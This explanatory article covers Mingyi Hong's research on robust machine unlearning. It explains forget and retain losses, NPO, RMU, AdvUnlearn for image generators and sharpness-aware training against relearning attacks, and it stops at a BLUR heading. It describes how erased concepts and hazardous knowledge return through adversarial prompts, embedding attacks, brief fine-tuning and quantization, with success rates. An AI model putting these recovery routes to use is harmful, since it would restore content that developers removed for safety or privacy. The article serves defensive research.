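# Mingyi Hong's research on robust machine unlearning for language and image models

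## Mingyi Hong and unlearning as an optimization problem

Machine unlearning methods change a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without being retrained from scratch. Researchers apply them to large language models, which generate text, and to image generators. Mingyi Hong, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Minnesota, studies unlearning as a problem in optimization, the mathematics of finding the values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible. Training a model is already an optimization problem, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Unlearning is harder because the model has to get worse at one thing while staying good at everything else.

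A further difficulty is that a model that seems to have forgotten something often still retains it, and a person can extract it with a little more effort. Most of Hong's work on unlearning since 2024 concerns this problem. He and his co-authors have built methods meant to make the forgetting last and have measured how often it fails.

### Hong's background and his part in the work

Hong received his first degree from Zhejiang University in 2005 and his doctorate from the University of Virginia in 2011, according to the University of Minnesota's profile *Mingyi Hong*. The university's *Celebrating faculty excellence in 2025-2026* (2026), published after its regents met in May 2026, lists him among the new full professors. He has also been an Amazon Scholar, a position that academics hold alongside their university posts. The title appears in a footnote to *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*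 (2024), which Hong co-wrote with Bu, Jin and colleagues, and in his speaker biography for ICCOPT, an optimization conference, in July 2025.

Much of his earlier research dealt with non-convex problems, where the loss has many valleys and an algorithm that keeps stepping downhill can get stuck in a shallow one. The same algorithm would reach the bottom of a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. Hong's best-known framework for non-convex problems, described in the University of Minnesota's *Professor Mingyi Hong elevated to IEEE Fellow*, breaks a highly non-convex problem into a series of simple ones, and engineers use it in signal processing. In 2025 the optimization society of INFORMS, an association for operations research, gave him its Egon Balas Prize for his contributions to the field.

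Hong's contribution to the unlearning papers varies a good deal. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the research group. Hong is the last author of two papers whose first author, Hadi Reisizadeh, belongs to his group, OptimAI-Lab. *BLUR*, by Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), presents a method for language models that gives forgetting priority over everything else. The other paper introduces leak@k, a test of whether forgotten material reappears when a model answers the same question many times. OptimAI-Lab announced in May 2026 that the machine learning conference ICML had accepted the paper.

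Two other papers come from Sijia Liu's group at Michigan State University, with Liu as last author. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), introduced AdvUnlearn, a defense for image generators. Hong is seventh of nine authors on that paper and fifth of six on *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, by Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025). Both are better read as work by Liu's group to which Hong contributed, but the two men collaborate closely. Liu is a co-author of BLUR and of the leak@k paper. Hong also reports on the University of Minnesota's page *Mingyi Hong* that he, Liu and a third researcher won a two-year grant for unlearning research in May 2025 from the technical AI safety program of Open Philanthropy, a funding organization.

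The rest of Hong's work on unlearning is connected to Amazon. He is last author on the paper by Bu and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company. He is also one of nine organizers of SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public contest in removing sensitive content from language models. The ACL Anthology, an online library of language-processing papers, lists him eighth on its page *Mingyi Hong*.

### Why remove knowledge from a model

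One motive for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, list copyright as another motive alongside privacy and cite the lawsuit in which the New York Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of training models on its articles. Safety is also a motive, because a model may have learned facts that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and an image generator may produce nudity that its developer does not want.

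Developers could in principle delete the unwanted data and retrain the model from scratch. Fan and colleagues note that this guarantees exact unlearning but requires too much computation to be practical for large models. Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and each would require another full training run.

The retrained model is still the ideal. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as the search for a model whose answers are as close as possible to those of a model that never saw the data. The unlearned model should therefore lose the unwanted knowledge but keep its other abilities. Researchers can check the result properly only if someone has trained the comparison model, which is practical for small, purpose-built tests.

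This research often uses three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, MUSE contains Harry Potter books and news articles, and WMDP contains questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Retrained models exist for TOFU and MUSE but not for WMDP, so for WMDP researchers look at how many of the hazardous questions the model still gets right.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

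With no retrained model to imitate, most methods replace the ideal with two sets of examples. The forget set holds the data whose influence is to go, and the retain set holds data on which the model should keep performing well. The standard problem is then to

minimize over θ:  forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights. The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The model loses its general ability if λ is too small and keeps the unwanted knowledge if λ is too large.

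Unlearning methods differ mainly in their forget loss. The oldest choice, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Instead of lowering −log p, it lowers log p on the forget set, making the unwanted answer less and less likely. But log p has no lower bound. Halving p lowers the loss by about 0.69 whether p starts at one half or at one in a billion, so the algorithm has no natural stopping point and keeps changing the weights, which damages the model's other abilities. When Reisizadeh and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU with a small Llama model, the model's general usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.00.

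Gradient difference keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain loss. In the same experiment, with 5% of the authors to forget, usefulness then fell only to 0.52. But forget quality, a score of how closely the model resembles the retrained one (which scores 1), was still practically zero. A model never trained on an author behaves differently from one that training has pushed away from the right answer without limit.

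Bu and colleagues worked on balancing the two terms. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest. If one gradient is much longer than the other, it dominates the update, so they scale both to the same length before subtracting one from the other. Each sufficiently small step then improves performance on the retain set and worsens it on the forget set. They also adjust the step size automatically during the run.

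Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget loss itself. It treats the forget set as a collection of answers to avoid, and compares the current model with the original one:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive number chosen in advance. At the start, p equals p₀ and the update to the weights is exactly as strong as in gradient ascent. The update weakens as p falls. With β set to 1, it has about 18% of its initial strength when the answer is ten times less likely, and it approaches zero as p falls further. The loss cannot fall below zero, so examples that the model has already forgotten have little further effect on the weights. A smaller β makes the method behave more like gradient ascent. Ren and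 colleagues report a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but this does not rule out divergence.

The measurements by Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest a real but partial improvement. On TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.40 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, but only 0.08 when it had to forget 10%. On MUSE's news articles, NPO kept more of the knowledge in the retain set than gradient difference did (37.5 against 22.9; the original model scored 55.2). Part of that advantage came from forgetting less, since NPO also scored 43.9 on the forget set, against 31.3 for gradient difference and 33.1 for the retrained model.

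Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than directly on its answer probabilities. On the forget set it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, and on the retain set it keeps them close to their original values. RMU works well for removing hazardous knowledge. Using Zephyr-7B, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. NPO left biology accuracy at 42.5% and reduced MMLU accuracy to 40.0%.

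It is unclear whether these methods actually remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove it, and RMU as one meant to suppress it, so that the model may still contain the material but behaves as if it did not. Suppression may be enough to keep a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen, but a legal duty to erase may require more. Ren and colleagues also review evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it in practice. Liu's lecture slides, *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, illustrate this with a boy who hides the trash in his room when his mother tells him to take it out, and a dog that finds it from one small sample of the smell.

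### Min-max and bi-level optimization

Unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it, and this is hard to rule out when training includes no search for what remains. One remedy is to add an opponent to the training problem, as in adversarial training, which researchers developed for image classifiers. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier misidentify the object in a photograph. Adversarial training therefore alternates between attacking the classifier and updating it. An attack procedure searches, within a set limit, for the change that raises the classifier's loss the most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, and the search starts again against the new weights.

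This is min-max optimization. If δ is the attacker's change and ρ the limit on its size, the problem is to

minimize over θ the maximum, over all δ no larger than ρ, of loss(θ, δ)

The trainer tries to lower the same loss that the attacker tries to raise, which makes the problem a zero-sum game. The limit ρ also matters because the model is trained only against changes up to that size.

Bi-level optimization gives each side its own objective. At the upper level, the trainer picks θ to minimize F(θ, δ*), where δ* is the δ that minimizes G(θ, δ) at the lower level. If G = −F, this is a min-max problem, but the two objectives can differ in any way. Zhang and colleagues chose the bi-level form for image generators because the original form of adversarial training forces the attacker's objective to be the exact opposite of the defender's. A defender may also care about the quality of harmless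 images, which doesn't matter to an attacker. The lower level can also hold a task that takes priority instead of an attacker, and Reisizadeh and colleagues put forgetting there.

Hong had worked on both kinds of problem well before he used them for unlearning. He co-wrote a survey of non-convex min-max optimization in 2020. In a later paper, he and two co-authors examined min-max problems that seem easy, in which a linear constraint ties the two players' choices together. They showed that these problems are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

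For bi-level problems, Hong, Wai, Wang and Yang published a two-timescale algorithm in the SIAM Journal on Optimization in 2023. It updates both levels together, taking larger steps at the lower level and smaller ones at the upper, so that the lower-level solution can keep up with a slowly shifting target. This avoids solving the lower-level problem afresh before every upper-level step, which would take too much computation with a large model. Little of the theory on bi-level problems carries over directly to language models because, as Reisizadeh and colleagues point out, most existing methods assume that at least one of the two levels is convex, and in language-model unlearning neither is.

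The opponent's allowed actions should depend on how the forgotten material can get out, and the papers Hong has worked on deal with three routes. Zhang and colleagues study altered prompts for image generators, while Fan and colleagues study brief fine-tuning on a few forgotten examples. The third route is repeated sampling of answers to the same question, which leak@k measures.

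## 2024: erasing concepts from image generators so that altered prompts do not restore them

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. Starting with an image of random noise, a larger network called the UNet uses the embedding to estimate the noise to remove. The program subtracts some of that noise and repeats the process, often 50 times, until a clean picture remains. Developers train the UNet by adding noise to captioned pictures and adjusting its weights until its estimates match the noise they added.

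The prompt steers the picture because it changes the UNet's estimate at every step. Concept erasure, as researchers call unlearning in image generators, tries to break that steering for one object, style or kind of content. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a widely used method from 2023, reverses it. ESD trains the UNet so that its estimate for the unwanted concept c approaches

ε₀(∅) − η × (ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅))

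Here ε₀(c) is the original model's noise estimate for a prompt that names the concept, ε₀(∅) is its estimate for an empty prompt, and the positive number η sets the strength of the erasure. The difference in brackets is what the concept contributes to the estimate. Ordinary generation adds this contribution, but ESD subtracts it, which moves the picture away from the concept.

But ESD trains only on the concept's name, and many other prompts can lead to the same picture. Zhang and colleagues tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that automatically searches for small additions to a prompt that bring an erased concept back. Nudity returned in 73.24% of cases with ESD and in 80% to 98% with three other erasure methods. The alterations cause most of the failure. In *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model treated with ESD produced nudity for 20.42% of the test prompts as written and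 for 76.05% after the attack.

### How AdvUnlearn works

AdvUnlearn searches for altered prompts that restore an erased concept as part of training. In each of 1,000 rounds, it solves the lower level of a bi-level problem and then takes one step on the upper level.

At the lower level, the algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a prompt that revives the concept. It starts with a random addition to the prompt and adjusts it over 30 steps to bring the partly erased model's noise estimate closer to the original model's estimate for the concept. The result, c*, is the most effective prompt the search has found against the current weights. At the upper level, the algorithm keeps c* fixed and updates the weights to erase it the way ESD erases the concept's plain name. The next round needs a new search because an update that blocks one prompt may not block others.

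The upper-level loss also has a retain term:

ESD loss(θ, c*) + γ × average over retain prompts r of ‖ε_θ(r) − ε₀(r)‖²

ε_θ(r) is the current model's noise estimate for a harmless prompt r, and ε₀(r) is the original model's. The term is zero when the model treats harmless prompts exactly as before, and it grows with the square of the difference. Zhang and colleagues set its weight γ to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

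The retain set consists of 243 prompts, and each update uses five of them chosen at random. The researchers inserted object names from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into the template "a photo of [object]". They then had a language model such as GPT-4 remove any prompt likely to lead to the unwanted concept. Attack success on nudity was 21.13% with the filtered COCO prompts, 38.03% with unfiltered COCO prompts, and 45.07% with filtered prompts that used names from ImageNet, another photograph collection. The filter probably helps because a retain prompt close to the concept, such as one about revealing clothes, trains the model to keep part of what the ESD loss is meant to erase.

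### Where to apply the training

The final design came out of a series of experiments on nudity with Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Method | Part trained | Retain term | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | no | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
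| ESD | text encoder | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain adversarial training lowered attack success by about 30 percentage points, but it also made pictures for harmless prompts visibly worse, because the ESD loss covers only the unwanted concept. The retain term restored most of the quality but removed most of the gain in robustness, leaving attack success only about 8 points lower than with ordinary ESD. When training changed the UNet, the gain in robustness seems to have depended largely on damage to the model as a whole.

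Training the text encoder instead improved attack success much more than FID, which improved slightly. The encoder has fewer weights than the UNet, so it trains faster, and every prompt passes through it before image generation starts. However, training can easily damage it. ESD on the encoder without a retain term stopped nearly every attack, but its FID of 59.10 means that the model had lost much of its ability to generate anything else. A low attack rate is therefore meaningful only if the model can still generate other images. ScissorHands and EraseDiff, for example, reached attack rates of 7.04% and 2.11% on nudity, but had FIDs above 100 and produced similar images whatever the prompt.

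AdvUnlearn also faces this trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.7, pictures matched their prompts better, but attack success rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. At the setting they chose, pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well than with ordinary ESD. The CLIP score, which measures this match (higher is better), was 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the original model.

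The experiments do not include a text encoder trained with the retain term but without the adversarial search, so they do not directly show how much the search contributes there. A faster variant of AdvUnlearn, which replaces the 30 search steps with one, gives some indirect evidence. It cuts the time per iteration from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds on a single graphics processor, or from about 22 hours to three and a half over 1,000 iterations. The faster variant had an FID of 19.92, and attack success rose to 28.87%, so the longer search appears to lower attack success by about 8 percentage points.

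### Styles, objects and other generators

AdvUnlearn did better on styles and objects than on nudity. After it erased Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases, against 36% for ESD, the next best method. Its FID of 16.96 was close to the original model's. For churches, the attack succeeded in 6% of cases, against 60% for ESD. ScissorHands also had a 6% rate, but its FID was 68.02. For parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a fish), AdvUnlearn's rates were between 4% and 14%.

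Nudity is harder to erase than styles or objects because a prompt can lead to it without mentioning it. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required many more layers. Nudity was also the only task on which a competing method that still produced usable images was more robust than AdvUnlearn. That method, SalUn, changes only the weights most relevant to the concept. It held attack success to 11.27%, but its image quality was worse, with an FID of 33.62 against 19.34 for AdvUnlearn.

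A text encoder is a separate module, so a developer can train it with one generator and install it in another. An encoder trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4 reduced the success rate of attacks meant to produce nudity from 95.74% to 16.20% when installed in the very similar v1.5. The rate fell less in two generators that differ more from v1.4, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, and FID rose by about four points in each. A developer would have to test the encoder in each new generator before relying on it.

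### Whether the robustness held

Later tests largely confirm that AdvUnlearn resists altered prompts. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in AdvUnlearn 3.40% of the time and another text attack 0.00%. *UnHype* (2026) reports the same figures, so the two papers probably share one measurement.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested AdvUnlearn with ordinary prompts that suggest an object without naming it, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack, which implies a horse. Across five objects (four animals and castles), the original model drew the unnamed object in 58.7% of cases and AdvUnlearn drew it in 9.0%. When the prompt named the object, AdvUnlearn suppressed it in 98.5% of cases.

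The protection is much weaker when an attacker can bypass the text. Zhang and colleagues already found this with an attack on embeddings. The attacker has far more options there because an embedding can take any value, while a typed prompt can only combine words from a fixed vocabulary. This attack succeeded in 39.44% of nudity cases and in 24% to 48% of cases for Van Gogh's style and the four objects. *BARRIER* reports a higher rate for nudity, 66.31%. *SuMa* (2025) also found AdvUnlearn vulnerable to the embedding attack. In *TINA+* (2026), a text attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 23.24% of nudity cases, close to the original figure, but a test that bypasses the text succeeded in 92.37%.

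The design of AdvUnlearn explains much of this gap. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that remove knowledge of a concept from those that only suppress it by redirecting the model's response to a prompt, which they call avoidance. They did not test AdvUnlearn, but it fits their description of avoidance because it trains only the text encoder and leaves the weights of the UNet, which generates the image, unchanged.

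Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested whether models treated with nine erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, still held the erased concepts. They took pictures of an erased concept and worked backwards to the starting noise from which the model would redraw each one. If the model had lost the concept, the redrawn pictures should be poor or the starting noise should be very unlikely to occur. Neither was true of AdvUnlearn. For nudity, its redrawn pictures were as faithful as those of the original model (34.22 decibels against 34.21, where higher is better), and a detector found nudity in all of them. The starting noise was about as likely to occur in both models.

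This is strong evidence that the UNet can still draw the concept, but the test doesn't measure memory alone. It requires access to the model's weights and starts from a finished picture. It can even partly reconstruct a photograph of a church after the researchers cut it into tiles and shuffled them, although much less faithfully, so some of the score reflects a general ability to redraw any picture the tester supplies. Testing a model trained without the concept would show how much of the score comes from that ability, but Rusanovsky and colleagues compared the erased models only with the original.

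### Later methods

Kim, Min and Yang introduced RACE, which also uses adversarial training to erase concepts, in the same year as AdvUnlearn. They reported that it reduced the success of attacks that restore nudity by 30%. Later methods have tried to block attacks through embeddings, improve the target of the erasure, or reduce the compute needed to search for attacks.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two stages. The first uses adversarial training only to find embeddings that revive the concept. The second erases the concept while protecting a set of related harmless concepts generated with GPT-4. According to *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer*, published by MBZUAI, where several of the researchers work, STEREO matched AdvUnlearn at removing artistic styles. It does better than AdvUnlearn against the embedding attack. *BARRIER*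 reports that this attack succeeded against STEREO in only 4.21% of nudity cases, and that the two methods had almost identical FIDs.

However, FID does not capture much of STEREO's damage to other concepts. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could still draw objects closely related to an erased one, such as donkeys after horses were erased. AdvUnlearn drew the correct object in 71.5% of these pictures and STEREO in only 18.0%. For unrelated objects, AdvUnlearn scored 99.4% and STEREO 70.8%. STEREO also does not remove erased concepts completely. Lu and colleagues let the original model complete 10 of 50 drawing steps, then passed the unfinished picture to the erased model. STEREO produced a recognizable version of the erased concept in 21.2% of cases, compared with 78.0% for the original model.

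Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model. Their theorem can be written as

damage ≥ κ × (1 − leak rate) / L

The damage is the average shift in the model's activations for other concepts. The leak rate is an upper limit on the probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept. κ is the share of the concept's activations that other concepts also use, and L is a limit on how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations shift. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure must disturb other concepts. The measurements follow this pattern. STEREO preserved 32% of neighboring concepts after erasing castles, which overlap little with their neighbors (κ about 0.27), but 2% after erasing dogs, which overlap much more (κ about 0.89).

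The researchers checked the theorem's assumptions only for certain prompts and methods, and a shift in activations is an indirect measure of how much the images degrade. The experiments also covered only objects, so the result may not hold for nudity or artistic styles. Still, none of the 13 methods tested suppressed more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of neighboring concepts. AdvUnlearn was among the methods that better balanced these two goals.

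AEGIS tries to improve the trade-off by changing what the model learns to move away from. Li and colleagues argue that "nudity" belongs to a cluster of words that includes "naked" and "erotic", and that moving the model away from one word leaves the others available to an attacker. AEGIS therefore searches for a target near the center of the cluster. Adding such a target to AdvUnlearn reduced attack success from 64.79% to 5.63%. Zhang and colleagues reported the 64.79% for the weaker UNet version. Attack success against the recommended text-encoder version was 21.13%, so the improvement over that version is probably smaller. AEGIS needs no retain set. It limits how far the weights move from their original values, and it drops the part of that correction that would work against the erasure.

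Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) address the computing time of concept erasure in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. AdvUnlearn estimates its attack loss from a single random noise sample at each search step, which saves time but makes the search less precise. In their comparison, a search with ten samples per step found embeddings that produced pictures closer to the erased concept. Their method, S-GRACE, needs only one sample for the whole search because it uses the original text encoder to keep the search close to the concept's meaning. Like AdvUnlearn, it trains the text encoder, and it erases a concept in about four minutes.

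*UnHype* reports that two text attacks succeeded 0.00% and 1.05% of the time, while the same attacks succeeded 3.40% and 0.00% of the time against AdvUnlearn. These differences are too small to separate the methods, and some researchers have begun to judge erasure by what the UNet can still reconstruct. The main test in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) gives the erased model a partly finished picture containing traces of the concept and checks whether the model reconstructs the concept. The test also supplies a training signal, so the erasure works directly against reconstruction as well as against prompts.

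## 2025: language models that resist relearning, and forgetting put first

Anyone who can change a language model's weights may be able to undo its unlearning without a clever prompt. Fan and colleagues showed this with Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and the biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus the model's accuracy, so a higher score means more forgetting. NPO, the loss that treats the forget set as answers to avoid, raised the score from about 0.36 to 0.74, about what a model would get by guessing among four options. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model with one pass over a few examples from the forget set. The score fell to 0.57 after 20 examples, 0.39 after 40 and 0.37 after 60, close to the original model's score.

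This is a relearning attack. Sixty examples are unlikely to teach a model a whole field it never knew, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The threat is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them.

### Training against changes to the weights

AdvUnlearn trains an image generator against altered prompts. Fan and colleagues apply the same idea to altered weights. If f is the forget loss, r the retain loss and δ the attacker's change to the weights θ, the problem is to

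minimize over θ the maximum, over all δ no larger than ρ, of f(θ + δ) + λ × r(θ)

The change δ does not appear in the retain loss because the attacker is only trying to recover the forgotten material.

Searching for the worst δ at every training step would take too long, but a short formula gives a good approximation. Over a small enough distance the loss is almost a straight slope, so f(θ + δ) is close to f(θ) + δ · ∇f(θ), where ∇f(θ) is the gradient. Only the last term depends on δ. It is largest when δ points in the direction of the gradient and is as long as the limit allows:

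δ* = ρ × ∇f(θ) / ‖∇f(θ)‖

The double bars stand for length. Putting this change back into the loss gives

f(θ + δ*) ≈ f(θ) + ρ × ‖∇f(θ)‖

The trainer therefore minimizes the forget loss plus a penalty on its steepness. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had introduced to help models perform well on new data. The algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ along the forget gradient, computes the gradient again at that point, and returns to the original weights. It then updates them with the new forget gradient and the ordinary retain gradient. SAM adds one gradient computation per step.

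To see why steepness matters, suppose the forget loss depends on a single weight x, and equals 100x² in a sharp model and x² in a flat one. Both losses have their minimum, zero, at x = 0, so a test at that point finds no difference between the models. If an attacker then shifts x by 0.1, the loss rises to 1 in the sharp model but only to 0.01 in the flat one. The flat model's loss reaches 1 only after a shift of 1, ten times as far. The penalty favors the flat model because its slope near the minimum is smaller. At x = 0.01, the slope is 0.02 in the flat model and 2 in the sharp one. Both slopes are zero at the minimum itself, but training moves in noisy steps and rarely settles exactly there.

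### How much longer the forgetting lasts

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, whereas SAM uses the worst change. A gradient penalty adds the steepness term to the loss directly. Curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short distance, and weight averaging combines the weights from several points in training.

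The table gives unlearning effectiveness on WMDP biology, averaged over five random draws of relearning examples. MMLU is accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 examples, one epoch | 60 examples, one epoch | 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
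| NPO + randomized smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO + curvature regularization | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

SAM slows relearning but does not stop it. The model trained with SAM kept nearly all of the forgetting after relearning on 20 examples, but had lost about three quarters of it after 60. Varied examples undid more of the forgetting than repeated ones. SAM scored 0.59 after three passes over 20 examples and 0.45 after one pass over 60, although the amount of training was the same. NPO alone had lowered general ability from about 0.58 to 0.44, and adding SAM lowered it only slightly further, to 0.42.

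SAM also helped other unlearning methods, though not equally. After relearning on 20 examples, gradient difference scored 0.65 with SAM and 0.45 without it, while RMU scored 0.42 with SAM and 0.39 without it. RMU, at 0.57 on MMLU, had kept far more general ability than NPO. Fan and colleagues argue that RMU is weak against relearning because it updates only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Applying SAM's weight changes to seven layers instead of three made RMU more robust, which supports this explanation.

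The benefit was smaller on MUSE, a benchmark built on books and news. NPO reduced the model's word-for-word recall of the news articles from 58.3 to zero, but relearning brought it back to 56.6, or to 51.5 with SAM. For the Harry Potter books, recall returned to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 in the original model. Knowledge of the books' content recovered to 45.3 with NPO and 38.3 with SAM.

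These results depend on the limit ρ, which the researchers set to 0.01. On the books, a limit of 0.001 gave no clear protection, and word-for-word recall after relearning was slightly higher than with plain NPO (70.9). A limit of 0.1 lowered recall to 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues write that such a large limit hinders forgetting. But their figures show complete forgetting before the attack, so the large limit seems to have made the model less useful instead.

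Smoothing also helped against adversarial prompts, even though training had included only changes to the weights. When the researchers put automatically generated text in front of WMDP questions, NPO lost much of its effectiveness, while NPO with SAM or randomized smoothing lost none. Under attack, the NPO model's predictions for the first few words of an answer were still close to the original model's, whereas smoothing changed the predictions from the first words onward. This may explain the difference, because the first words can lead into the rest of the answer.

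*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by researchers outside Hong's circle, reports a similar effect in models that describe pictures. The study used SAM in unlearning to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the image. With an earlier unlearning method, relearning on 140 examples raised the share of LLaVA-v1.5 captions containing such errors from 41.8% to 48.9%, close to the 49.4% measured before unlearning. With SAM, the share rose only from 34.4% to 34.6%. The protection varies between models, however, and in mPLUG-Owl the share rose from 37.3% to 45.8% even with SAM. The paper also notes that relearning can happen by accident, when a developer fine-tunes a model for a new task on data that overlaps with what it was meant to forget.

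Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can also accidentally bring back knowledge removed with NPO, according to *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Liu's group without Hong. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, affected how much returned. Less returned when the optimizer used only the sign of each number in its update direction than when it used full precision. Lang and colleagues argue that coarse, noisy updates lead training to regions where small changes in the weights do less harm. Their explanation fits the case for smoothing, and changing the optimizer requires no change to the forget loss.

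### An independent test of fourteen methods

In July 2026 a larger test by other researchers found that the weakness remained. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 forget examples, then asked it about other parts of the forget set and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. A substantial part of the forgotten material returned with every method. The fourteen included seven reinforced versions of NPO, among them SAM, randomized smoothing, curvature regularization and weight averaging. On a small Llama model, plain NPO scored 0.35 after the fine-tuning, the SAM version 0.41, and the seven reinforced versions 0.41 on average (lower is better).

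These figures do not show that SAM makes relearning easier, because the models had not forgotten equally well before the attack. At that point, the SAM version scored 0.762 and plain NPO 0.296 on a combined measure of what remained, where lower is better. The SAM version had also kept about twice as much general usefulness. The WMDP comparison by Fan and colleagues is better evidence on whether SAM slows relearning, since all the models started from almost the same score. The TOFU test is better evidence that the weakness is widespread, though its severity varied. On MUSE's news articles, the average score across 13 methods rose only from 0.047 to 0.053 after the attack.

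Yin and colleagues trace the problem to the point at which unlearning stops. They compared the probability each model gave the correct word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word) with the probability it gave the strongest competitor, at the place in the answer where the model was least certain. In the retrained model, which was never trained on the authors in the forget set, the correct word was typically about one fifty-fifth as likely as the competitor. After NPO it was about one eighth as likely, and in the SAM version about half as likely. Across 14 methods and three model sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models left the correct word more likely, relative to its competitor, than the retrained model did. Yin and colleagues call this gap the margin cliff.

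Their explanation for NPO is that its push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely, and has almost vanished once the model has suppressed the key words. But the retain loss keeps acting, and it also reinforces parts of the forgotten answers because the forget and retain sets share much of their language. In TOFU, about 44% of the word pairs in the forget set also appear in the retain set. Training settles where the two forces balance, which is above the retrained model's level. Adding SAM changes where the algorithm measures the forget gradient, but the push from the forget loss still fades.

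This explanation does not cover four of the fourteen methods, including gradient difference and RMU. Their forget gradient does not vanish, and the researchers assume rather than derive that the retain loss preserves the answers. The size of the gap predicts how much returns after relearning, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in the smallest model and 0.78 in the largest. But that calculation pools the original models with versions treated by the researchers' own remedy, so the difference between the two groups may account for some of the correlation.

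The remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a forget loss that keeps updating the weights after the model has suppressed the correct words. It reduced the average score after the attack from 0.41 to 0.18. As with AdvUnlearn, part of the added robustness came from losing things the model should have kept. Average usefulness on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and in one published example the treated model answered with a string of punctuation marks. In the two larger models, accuracy on MMLU stayed within 0.03 of its earlier value for eleven of the fourteen methods, so much of the damage may be to knowledge close to the forget set.

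### BLUR: forgetting before retaining

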